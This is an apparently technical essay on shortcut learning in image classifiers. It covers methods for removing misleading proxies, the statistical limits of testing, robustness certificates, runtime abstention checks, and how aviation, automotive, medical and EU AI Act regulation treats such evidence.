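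Counterfactual images make a concept easier to judge by showing how a picture changes when the concept does. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) change one concept in an encoder's features and use an image generator to turn the changed features back into a picture. They rank the concepts by how often changing them switches the classifier's answer. A person then compares the pictures from before and after each change and decides whether the concept is legitimate evidence.

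On a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the method found the graffiti shortcut again and a new one, a central view down a receding railway track. The pictures also helped correct some misleading automatic names. For instance, a concept named "bin" actually changed the body of the car. One round of repair raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

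This is stronger evidence than a map because it shows that the classifier's output changes with the concept. But the method can find only proxies that are on its list of concepts and that the generator can draw. Even if the generator reproduced a trace of JPEG compression, the person comparing the two pictures would probably see no difference.

### Rebalancing, retraining and augmentation

Rebalancing the training data removes the link between a known proxy and the label. In the earlier archive of 20,000 images, 950 diseased and 950 healthy patients had a marker, while 50 diseased and 18,050 healthy patients had none. If the hospital trained the classifier on equal numbers from these four groups, the marker would no longer predict the disease.

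But the smallest group has only 50 images, so the balanced set would contain 200 images, or 1% of the archive. The hospital could instead keep all the images and weight the rare ones more heavily. Each of those 50 would then count as much as 361 healthy images without markers, and a large network might memorise them. Someone would also have to record whether each image had a marker. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out that such labels are expensive and can't easily describe a proxy that consists of particular pixels.

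Retraining only the last layer needs fewer balanced images. The earlier layers turn the image into features, and the last layer weights them. Retraining the last layer should work if the network has learned the real features as well as the proxy, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks did when exceptions were common enough, but it can't add a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

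Zheng and colleagues' method retrains the last layer without labels for the proxy. It looks for features shared by images from different classes that the network gives the same label, then trains the last layer not to use them. For example, if a network labels both waterbirds and some landbirds "waterbird", the shared feature may be water. The method needs a separate set of images that includes some of these mistakes, because it can't detect a proxy that predicts the correct class for every image in the set.

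Augmentation changes the proxy at random during training, for instance by adding rulers to pictures of both cancers and harmless moles. Developers don't need a record of which images had rulers originally, but they do need to know what kind of cue to change. Broad changes can cover several cues at once, as Stojnić and colleagues found with blur and colour changes, but broad changes can also remove real evidence. For example, random colour changes would be a poor choice for stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis.

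### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop learning once a proxy gives it the right answers. A generative classifier instead learns *p*(*x*|*y*), the probability of the image given each label, and chooses the label with the largest *p*(*x*|*y*)*p*(*y*). It has to model the whole image, so it should learn the real features as well as the proxy, without anyone having to identify the proxy first.

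Li and colleagues, who reported the gaps between groups on CelebA and Waterbirds, built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The classifier adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. The table compares accuracy on the hardest group or on new data when developers know nothing about the proxy.

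| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Camelyon17, new hospital | Satellite images, worst region in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% |
| Training twice, with more weight on the first network's mistakes | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| Balancing the classes | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% |

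The gains on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 are large, but on CelebA, balancing the classes alone did almost as well. The comparison is not a fair test of last-layer retraining, which normally balances the groups and so needs labels for the proxy.

The generative image models were also much bigger, with 395 million weights compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Size is unlikely to explain the results, because larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. But the models have to process each image many times, which Li and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical for now.

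In simulations, generative classifiers relied most on whichever feature agreed with the label most consistently. This helped when the real feature was very consistent and the proxy was right 90% of the time. When the real feature was noisier, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one. A perfect proxy, like those in Thesing and colleagues' experiments, would be at least as consistent as the real feature, so a generative classifier might well rely on it too.

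### When removal makes things worse

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, in the hope that the network will rely less on shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses this for a linear last layer. The L1 penalty, based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours rules that use few features. If a real feature and a shortcut match perfectly in the training data, it may keep the shortcut and discard the real feature. The L2 penalty, based on the sum of the squared weights, weakens real features along with shortcuts.

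An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues also state that it always reduces it. Suppose a real feature determines the label exactly and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature. Without a penalty, the best linear rule gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the best weights are 0.725 and 0.225, so the rule now uses the shortcut. This happens because the penalty is based on squared weights, and splitting one large weight into two smaller ones reduces the sum of their squares.

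Removing one proxy can also increase reliance on another. Zhiheng Li and others described this problem in a 2023 paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They made pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. When they used methods that targeted only one of these cues, the networks tended to rely more on the other. This makes sense if the real feature is harder to learn than the second proxy.

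Removing one proxy can also make a network less sensitive to others, but not always. The layer that Stojnić and colleagues added reduced sensitivity to compression, resizing and camera type, probably because all three leave traces in fine pixel detail. But a background and a nearby object are separate cues, so a network that loses one can still use the other. After removing a proxy, developers should therefore test again for every other proxy they know about, especially those unlike the one they removed.

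### Can anyone show that no false structure remains?

One mistake is enough to make a two-class classifier a false structure. Proving that a classifier is not one would therefore require showing that it is right about every possible image in the task, which is infeasible for photographs.

A more useful goal would be to show that the classifier doesn't rely on any proxy that could fail in use. Even this can't be shown from labelled images alone if the proxy matches the label in every picture, as the blue line did. A search through the network's concepts might find the line, but a person would still need knowledge that isn't in the labels to decide that the line is not part of what makes something a fire truck.

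None of these methods can give the guarantee that Thesing and colleagues wanted, because engineers cannot test for a cue that nobody has thought of, recorded or learned to recognise. They can show something narrower, for example that adding a ruler changes the label of no more than a certain share of images from a particular clinic. A list of such results may cover the most likely proxies.

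## What tests and runtime checks can prove

A developer who has removed every known proxy still has to show that the classifier works, usually with a test in which it makes few or no mistakes. How much this proves depends on how many images the test includes and how closely they resemble those the classifier will process in use.

### The rule of three

If a classifier fails on a share *p* of images, the probability that it passes *n* independent test images without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* images without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with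 100 such operations has shown only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

The rule assumes that the images in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a classifier always fails in one condition and never in any other, and that condition occurs in one test image in 10,000. A test of 3,000 images has a 74% chance of including no image with that condition. The tester then reports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is true for images like those in the test. At a site where the condition occurs in one image in ten, the failure rate is 100 times that bound. A test of 30,000 images would probably include the condition, but about three failures in 30,000 would look like an excellent result.

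A developer who knows about a condition can test it separately. If the failure rate is below 1% in every condition on a list, it is below 1% for any mix of those conditions, including the mix at an unusual hospital. To claim this for 50 conditions at once with 95% confidence, the developer needs to test about 690 images of each condition without a failure, compared with 300 for a single condition. That is practical for many uses, but the list can include only conditions that somebody has thought of.

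If the condition that triggers a failure never occurs in the test data, a larger test of the same kind will not reveal the failure. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this for two models that give identical outputs on all the test data. One model also puts a large weight on a cue that is absent from those data. Accuracy, confidence and every other measure calculated from the predictions are the same for both, but the answers of the model with the large weight change when the cue appears in use.

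Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a defect before use requires access to the model's internals, so nobody can certify that a closed commercial model is free of it. This seems too strong, because their proof covers only predictions on the test data. A tester could also send a closed model edited images, for example with a ruler added, though they would have to guess which cue to add.

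### How much testing rare failures need

The rule of three becomes discouraging when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Mislabels fewer than 1 image in 1,000 | 3,000 images |
| Misses fewer than 1 cancer in 100 | 300 cancers, from about 50,000 women screened |
| Causes no more deaths per mile than US traffic in 2013 | 275 million miles |
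| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The second row assumes six cancers per 1,000 women, close to the rates in the Swedish and German screening studies. The third row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance in that row. To estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the same cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a self-driving car was safe before its release.

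Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered nearly 275 million miles, though in service rather than in tests before release. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure in the table would apply only if nobody had died during those miles and the software had not changed.

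More frequent events allow a clearer comparison. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that a vehicle can be safer than human drivers, at least on the kinds of roads where it has driven, even if nobody knows which features its networks use. But the result applies to the whole vehicle, which carries lidar and radar as well as cameras.

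Aviation targets are far harder to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to wait about ten billion hours, more than a million years, to see its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. A vision system that takes ten images a second would process about 360 trillion images in ten billion hours. Enough computers might process them faster than real time, but people could not label them all. A simulator can label its images automatically, but the results would then depend on how closely those images resemble real ones.

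Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults become rarer and harder to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a neural network after a failure may be riskier than repairing a program, because it can change every weight and create new faults elsewhere.

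### Trust from other sources

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an observer should expect from a program after *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The system thus has an even chance of lasting another *t*₀ hours. An observer who wants an even chance of a million more hours but can test for only 1,000 must have more or less believed before the test that the system would last that long.

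*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, makes a similar objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The many precautions developers take before a car goes on the road justify some confidence in its safety, which the calculation leaves out. But the message adds that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

In most engineering, much of that initial confidence comes from understanding the design. Engineers can make a beam stronger than its expected load requires. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks such a margin, because its failures are caused by specific combinations of events rather than by too much of an identifiable stress. Nobody designed the rule a trained network follows, which is also a reason for a developer who suspects a false structure to begin with less confidence.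 Experience with earlier networks helps only a little. If ten networks from the same team have all met a requirement, an observer with no other information should give the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting it.

### Two networks can fail together

Redundancy may make a very low failure rate easier to reach, but it helps less if the networks rely on the same proxy. Suppose two networks each fail once in 1,000 images, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures were independent, the system would fail once in a million images. But if a shared proxy causes both to fail on one image in 2,000, the system will fail at least 500 times as often.

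The general calculation uses *θ*(*x*), the probability that a newly trained network will fail on image *x*. Two networks trained separately by the same procedure both fail with probability

E[*θ*(*x*)²] = E[*θ*(*x*)]² + Var[*θ*(*x*)].

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The second, the variance, is large when the networks' failures are concentrated on a few difficult images. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a misleading proxy makes certain images difficult for every network that learned it.

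Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Tests can show that failures are not independent, as they did here, but can rarely confirm independence for very reliable systems. If each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low.

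Networks trained on data from different hospitals should share fewer proxies, and a radar cannot detect a painted blue line. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, recommend a two-channel design that does not require measuring how dependent the channels are. They extend work by Littlewood and John Rushby, in which one channel is very reliable and the other is so simple that it may contain no faults. The probability that both fail is then at most the first channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second contains a fault. A neural network could be the first channel but hardly the second, because almost every image classifier makes some mistakes.

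### A network can pass and still be unstable

Bastounis and two others published a theorem in 2021 about problems where a stable network must have a different size. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can label every available image correctly and still be unstable, even when a stable network of the same design exists.

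Their theorem concerns inputs of *n* numbers and networks whose first hidden layer has at least 2*n* units. For infinitely many data distributions, all of which keep the two classes a minimum distance apart, the following is true of *M* training and test examples:

- Some network labels all the examples correctly but is unstable on nearly half of them. For any *q* between 0 and 1/2, the unstable share is at least about 1/2 − *q* with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*q*²*M*). On each of these examples, a small random change alters the label with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.
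- Another network of the same design labels all the examples correctly and is stable on all of them. The two networks' weights can be arbitrarily close.
- For certain other distributions, the second network is stable on all *M* examples with probability (1 − *k*/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ, but unstable on a future example with probability *k*/2ⁿ⁺¹, where *k* is a constant.

With 10,000 examples, the probability is above 99.9% that the first network is unstable on at least 48% of them. Its test score does not reveal this, and keeping its weights small does not prevent it. But a tester could easily find the problem by adding a little random noise to the images, because nearly half the labels would change. Ordinary image classifiers generally withstand small random noise and fail only when someone chooses the change carefully. The proof places many examples exactly on the network's decision boundary, which is unlikely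 with photographs.

The last result matters more for certification. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a network may be certifiably stable on all the available data, yet there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that the certificate will hold for future samples. They add that minimising the risk would require a dataset that grows exponentially with *n*.

The check provides statistical evidence, not certainty. By the rule of three, if a network is stable on 3,000 fresh images, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it will be unstable on fewer than 1 in 1,000 future images from the same source. This bound does not apply to an attacker who searches for unstable images, or to a new site where they are common.

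### What a robustness certificate covers

To show that a network is stable on even one image, a tester has to rule out every small change to it. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a failed attack cannot do this, because a different attack might succeed. A formal robustness certificate proves that the label stays the same for every image in a stated set *S*, such as all images whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. If *ψ*(*x*) is the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one, the verifier has to show that

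max over *x* in *S* of *ψ*(*x*) ≤ 0.

A complete verifier calculates the maximum exactly, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Faster verifiers calculate an upper limit by allowing each unit a wider range of outputs than it really has. For example, if a unit's input *s* lies between −1 and 3, the verifier may allow outputs up to the line ¾(*s* + 1). At *s* = 0 the real output is 0, but the verifier allows anything up to 0.75. If the upper limit for the whole network is no greater than zero, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the network may still be stable, but the verifier has not proved it.

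A valid certificate does not show that the network learned the right feature. Suppose *S* allows each colour value to change by 8 steps out of 255. No change that small can erase a bold blue line or draw a new one, so a network that relies on the line could easily get a certificate and still miss every fire truck without the line. A network that relies on rulers or surgical ink could also get a certificate.

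Certificates can exclude some faint proxies. In Thesing and colleagues' striped images, the rule that sums pixel brightness gives a different answer when every pixel shifts by slightly more than 0.01. No sound verifier could certify this rule for shifts of 0.02, although the rule would pass for shifts of 0.005.

Gokavarapu and colleagues extend these methods to distribution shift. If *ρ* measures how far the images have moved on average and *L* is a certified limit on how fast the loss can change as an image changes, then

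new average loss ≤ old average loss + *ρ* × *L*.

This requires the link between image and label to stay the same. The bound can also be too loose to help. With *L* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.05, for example, it adds 1 to a loss that cannot exceed 1. For the blue-line rule, *L* must be large, because erasing the line changes the answer completely. The bound would then correctly allow for total failure, but an engineer could not use it to judge whether failure was likely. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

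### Abstaining when unsure

No test covers every image, so many systems also run checks while in use. Some checks compare each new image with the training data to detect unfamiliar ones. Others withhold the classifier's label when its confidence is low and pass the image to a person.

To certify an abstaining classifier, developers run it on labelled calibration images and count the mistakes among the *m* images it accepts. They then calculate the highest error rate consistent with that count. If there are no mistakes, that rate is again about 3/*m*.

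*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested runtime checks on a ResNet-18 that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. One check abstained when the network's confidence was spread too evenly across the labels. With 1,000 calibration images and an error limit of 5%, it accepted 84.8% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those. Another check measured how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted class, a simple test of unfamiliarity. It was worse at identifying mistakes, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.92, and could not be certified with 250 calibration images. The experiment used only one network and no shifted images.

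Separate guarantees for each group of patients need much more data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Available Guardrails* how many accepted examples give an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples, while 50 groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, the 50 groups need 13,407 each. They also tested a skin-lesion classifier that was 86% accurate overall. It could answer for every image with an error limit of 20%, but for only 52% of images with a limit of 10%.

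### When the images change

These guarantees assume that the calibration images resemble those in use. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) allows some change, but assumes that the relationship between input and label stays the same and that no kind of input becomes more common by more than a fixed factor. In the example at the start of this section, the difficult condition became 1,000 times as common. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found that error rates exceeded their certified limits when the groups in the data changed, and attributed this to the broken assumption rather than to the statistical rules.

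Priye and colleagues tested a system that sorts users' written requests into categories and is meant to abstain from requests that fit none of them. They set its threshold so that at least 90% of accepted answers would be correct. When the share of requests that fitted no category rose to 30%, only 75.3% were correct. Reweighting the calibration data with the true new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct.

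They also turned some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting cannot help here, because the inputs contain no sign of the change. When they altered 5% of these answers, recalibrating on newly labelled examples restored the guarantee, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, they could not certify any threshold. A monitor that checked some of the answers detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

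*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found a similar blind spot in language models that make decisions. When only the frequencies of the classes changed, every detector based on confidence or the model's features missed the change, but a simple statistical test on the counts of predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of these changes.

In most cases, these checks would probably miss a misleading proxy in a familiar-looking image. In the earlier example, a marker usually accompanied disease in the archive, but the hospital uses just as many markers for an unrelated purpose. The archive contains both diseased and healthy images with and without markers, so none of the hospital's images need look unfamiliar. Abstention wouldn't help because the classifier stays confident, and counting labels wouldn't help because it flags as many patients as before. At a hospital with no markers, a count would reveal the problem,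 though each image would still look normal. A new scanner might be easier to detect because it changes every image. Among these experiments, Priye and colleagues' comes closest to a misleading proxy, but it used text and artificial errors, so it is only indirect evidence about images.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on power grids, recommends checking fresh samples from live use instead of trying to model the shift. A hospital could do the same, and would need few labels to find large problems. At the site where the classifier fails on one image in ten, 30 labelled images would include at least one failure 96% of the time. If a classifier missed every case of a disease that 5% of patients have, a hospital would need about 60 labelled images to have a 95% chance of noticing. For a cancer that affects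 six women in 1,000, it would need about 500. The hospital would have to repeat the check regularly because a proxy can stop working at any time, and the classifier may still wrongly clear patients between checks.

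## What certification asks for, and what a false structure leaves unproved

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a classifier before a hospital can use it and check its labels. The argument that test results can't justify that decision goes like this.

1. To certify a system, a regulator needs evidence that it meets its requirements throughout its operating conditions.
2. For a classifier that learned its rule from images, this evidence is mainly its performance on test images.
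3. Test performance supports a conclusion about untested conditions only if the learned rule still gives the right label there.
4. A false structure may not, and nobody can rule out that the classifier has learned one.
5. The evidence therefore falls short of what certification needs.

This argument depends only on a regulator needing some reason to expect the classifier's rule to keep working, whether or not that rule uses the features people use. But regulators often approve products on incomplete evidence, and developers have several ways to supply the missing evidence.

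### Ways to fill the gap

A developer can leave fewer operating conditions untested by declaring a narrower range of them, but can exclude only the conditions they have thought of. As adopted in 2020, UN Regulation No. 157 limited automated lane keeping systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A network that had learned a poor rule for recognising cyclists would seldom need to recognise one there. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also lets a developer specify better weather for the network than for the aircraft system around it.

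Another option is to collect data from every part of the operating conditions. EASA suggests dividing them into boxes by parameters such as altitude and time of day, and counting the images in each box. Ten parameters with ten steps each would give ten billion boxes. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls proving completeness in such cases a significant engineering hurdle.

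Even if every box is full, the data can contain a proxy. Suppose a developer treats the presence of a ruler as a parameter and has 5,000 skin images with rulers and 5,000 without. Both boxes look well filled, but every cancer could be in the one with rulers. The developer would have to count cancers and harmless moles separately in each box to discover this. If nobody had listed rulers as a parameter, the developer would have no such boxes to check. EASA concedes that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images".

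A developer can also add an independent sensor or a person, so that safety no longer depends mainly on the classifier. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a similar solution, because no finite test set can certify a network across a very large range of inputs. The added safeguard helps only to the extent that it and the classifier fail on different images, which is hard to establish. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

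Monitoring can catch a failing proxy, but only after the classifier has made some mistakes. That may be acceptable for a clinic that can call patients back, but not for an aircraft on its final approach.

These measures make the argument less worrying but do not refute it. A proxy is still dangerous if nobody listed it and the second channel also misses it, at least where the harm comes before anyone notices.

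### Why a short test is enough for a driver

Good performance might seem enough to certify a machine, since doctors and pilots also get their licences largely by performing well, and no examiner asks which features of an image they use.

The tests for people provide extremely weak statistical evidence. A driving test might cover 15 miles. By the rule of three, 15 miles without a serious mistake shows with 95% confidence only that the candidate makes fewer than one every five miles. Examiners pass candidates on this evidence because they already know a lot about people. Someone who can recognise a red fire truck will almost certainly recognise a yellow one, so nobody needs to test it. The fire-truck example shows why examiners can't assume this of a network.

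A licence also covers one person, whereas approval of a classifier covers every copy of it. If one radiologist has learned something wrong, her colleagues probably don't share the mistake. Airline pilots have to pass regular checks throughout their careers.

The comparison shows that regulators can manage without knowing which features a system uses if they have another reason to expect it to cope with new conditions. For a network, knowing the features would be one reason to expect this. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanations of a model to the structural inspection of a building, because both give information that a record of past performance does not. A perfect model would need no inspection, an objection the paper also mentions, but a regulator with a limited number of test images can't tell whether a model is perfect.

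### Aviation

EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance, but it is unusually specific about evidence. In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a network's weights, so EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished model, an approach it calls learning assurance.

Developers who follow the data requirements would catch some proxies. They have to look for errors and bias, including those caused by relying on a single source of data or by using different cameras in development and operation. Either could produce the kind of scanner trace that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training set. This is a weak form of independence, because two photographs of the same runway from the same flight would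 count as different data points.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do in operation than in development. One well-known bound on this gap *G* is

*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*],

where *N* is the number of training images, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* is the largest number of images that networks of the chosen design could label in every possible way. With *d* = 100,000, a million images and *δ* = 5%, the bound is 0.55. A network that made no mistakes in training could therefore be wrong on up to 55% of new images. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion images, and *d* is probably much larger for a modern image network. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models, and accepts bounds calculated from test results for now.

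Both kinds of bound assume that the images in operation come from the same source as those in development, so neither covers the case where a proxy stops working.

EASA's explainability objectives are the closest it comes to asking which features a network uses. Developers have to decide what engineers, regulators and accident investigators need to know about the system. At a minimum, the explanations should help to detect "residual bias" in the trained model and to show "absence of unintended behaviours". Reliance on a ruler or a scanner trace would count as either a bias or an unintended behaviour. But EASA lets the developer choose the method, and its examples include saliency maps, a type of attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps are unreliable for finding a proxy that nobody suspects, so a developer might meet the objective with evidence that reveals little about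 the network's rule.

Formal verification could in principle replace much of the testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance to another aircraft, so engineers can state exactly what the networks should do for a given range of inputs. They can't do the same for an image classifier that recognizes runways, because nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels.

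EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says these respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it plans a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation law. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define each system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor performance in service. It also plans to limit how critical a function AI can perform at first, and to forbid safety-related systems from learning while in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said in the same article that "black box" systems were unsuitable for safety-critical uses, which, taken literally, would rule out most deep networks.

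In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present. Comments are due by 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system, and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead. This is a sensible answer to the argument from false structures, because it drops the demand for complete proof. But it then relies mostly on the declared operating conditions, which can't bound the uncertainty from a cue that nobody listed.

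The industry's own standard is late. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Until the committee publishes it, developers have no agreed industry method for meeting EASA's objectives, and how much evidence about features they will need remains unsettled.

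### Road vehicles

Three standards deal with the safety of learned vision in cars, and none of them makes a manufacturer identify the features its network uses.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in glare. Manufacturers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness, and try to reduce the number of hazardous situations they don't know about. A situation in which a proxy stops matching the label is a triggering condition. Knowing the proxy would make that situation much easier to find, but manufacturers can also search by driving, simulation and expert analysis.

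ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers data sets from specification to maintenance and calls for an assurance argument that the AI's remaining weaknesses are acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around an assurance case and sets no pass mark for performance. Under either standard, an assessor could ask for evidence about a suspected proxy, but might accept test results and monitoring if they didn't suspect one.

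The UN rules have more legal force, because many countries use them to decide which vehicles can go on sale. Under Regulation No. 157, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety processes and documents, and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in use and report serious incidents. The UN's general rules for automated driving are broadly similar. The tests assess the whole vehicle, which is reasonable when it has several kinds of sensor, but the document audit will reveal a false structure only if the manufacturer has looked for one.

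### Medical devices

The FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices for more detail about their data than about the rule the model has learned. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that they describe where their training and test data came from, keep the two independent, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor the device. It also asked them to describe the model and its features. For older software, the features could be a list of measurements, such as the width and colour of a mole. Nobody chose the features of a deep network, so its maker may have little to report beyond the design.

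Reporting results by group can expose a model's reliance on a proxy if the groups happen to separate cases with the proxy from cases without it. Separate results for patients with and without a chest drain would have revealed the gap in the collapsed-lung model, but results by age and sex might not have.

The FDA also allows makers to get approval in advance for planned changes, such as retraining on new images. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application. This should help with distribution shift, because a maker can respond faster when a hospital buys a new scanner.

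Retraining can also change which proxies a network uses, and the ordinary test score may not reveal the change, as with D'Amour and colleagues' networks. An updated network that uses a new proxy could therefore pass a plan that checks only sensitivity and specificity on a fixed test set. Makers could guard against this by repeating any tests for known proxies after every update, with the same limits as for the original device.

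To examine a network's features, a regulator would also need access to its weights. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest several ways to provide this access for closed products, including audits at the developer's premises and leaving the weights with a trusted third party. Access would at least let an outside expert look for harmful proxies.

### Is unstable AI illegal in Europe?

In 2021, Bastounis and colleagues wrote that leading AI techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors" because they are so unstable. Their claim was based on the European Commission's outline of its planned AI law, which called for a "high level of robustness, security and accuracy" in high-risk systems. The EU has since passed and amended the AI Act, so their claim can now be compared with the law itself.

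Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and to inconsistencies in its surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

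Nobody has to comply with this article yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July 2026 and delayed many obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that the EU already regulates. The Act as passed in 2024 counted medical devices among those products. According to a research note from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) series, updated in October 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

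Even then, instability alone will not make a system illegal, because the "appropriate" level depends on the use. A camera at a border gate, where someone might wear a pattern designed to fool it, needs more protection than a hospital scanner whose images no outsider can alter. Lawmakers also listed adversarial examples among the attacks to manage, which suggests that they expected some vulnerability to remain. But a developer who knew that one invisible pattern changed most of a system's labels, and did nothing, might well be in breach.

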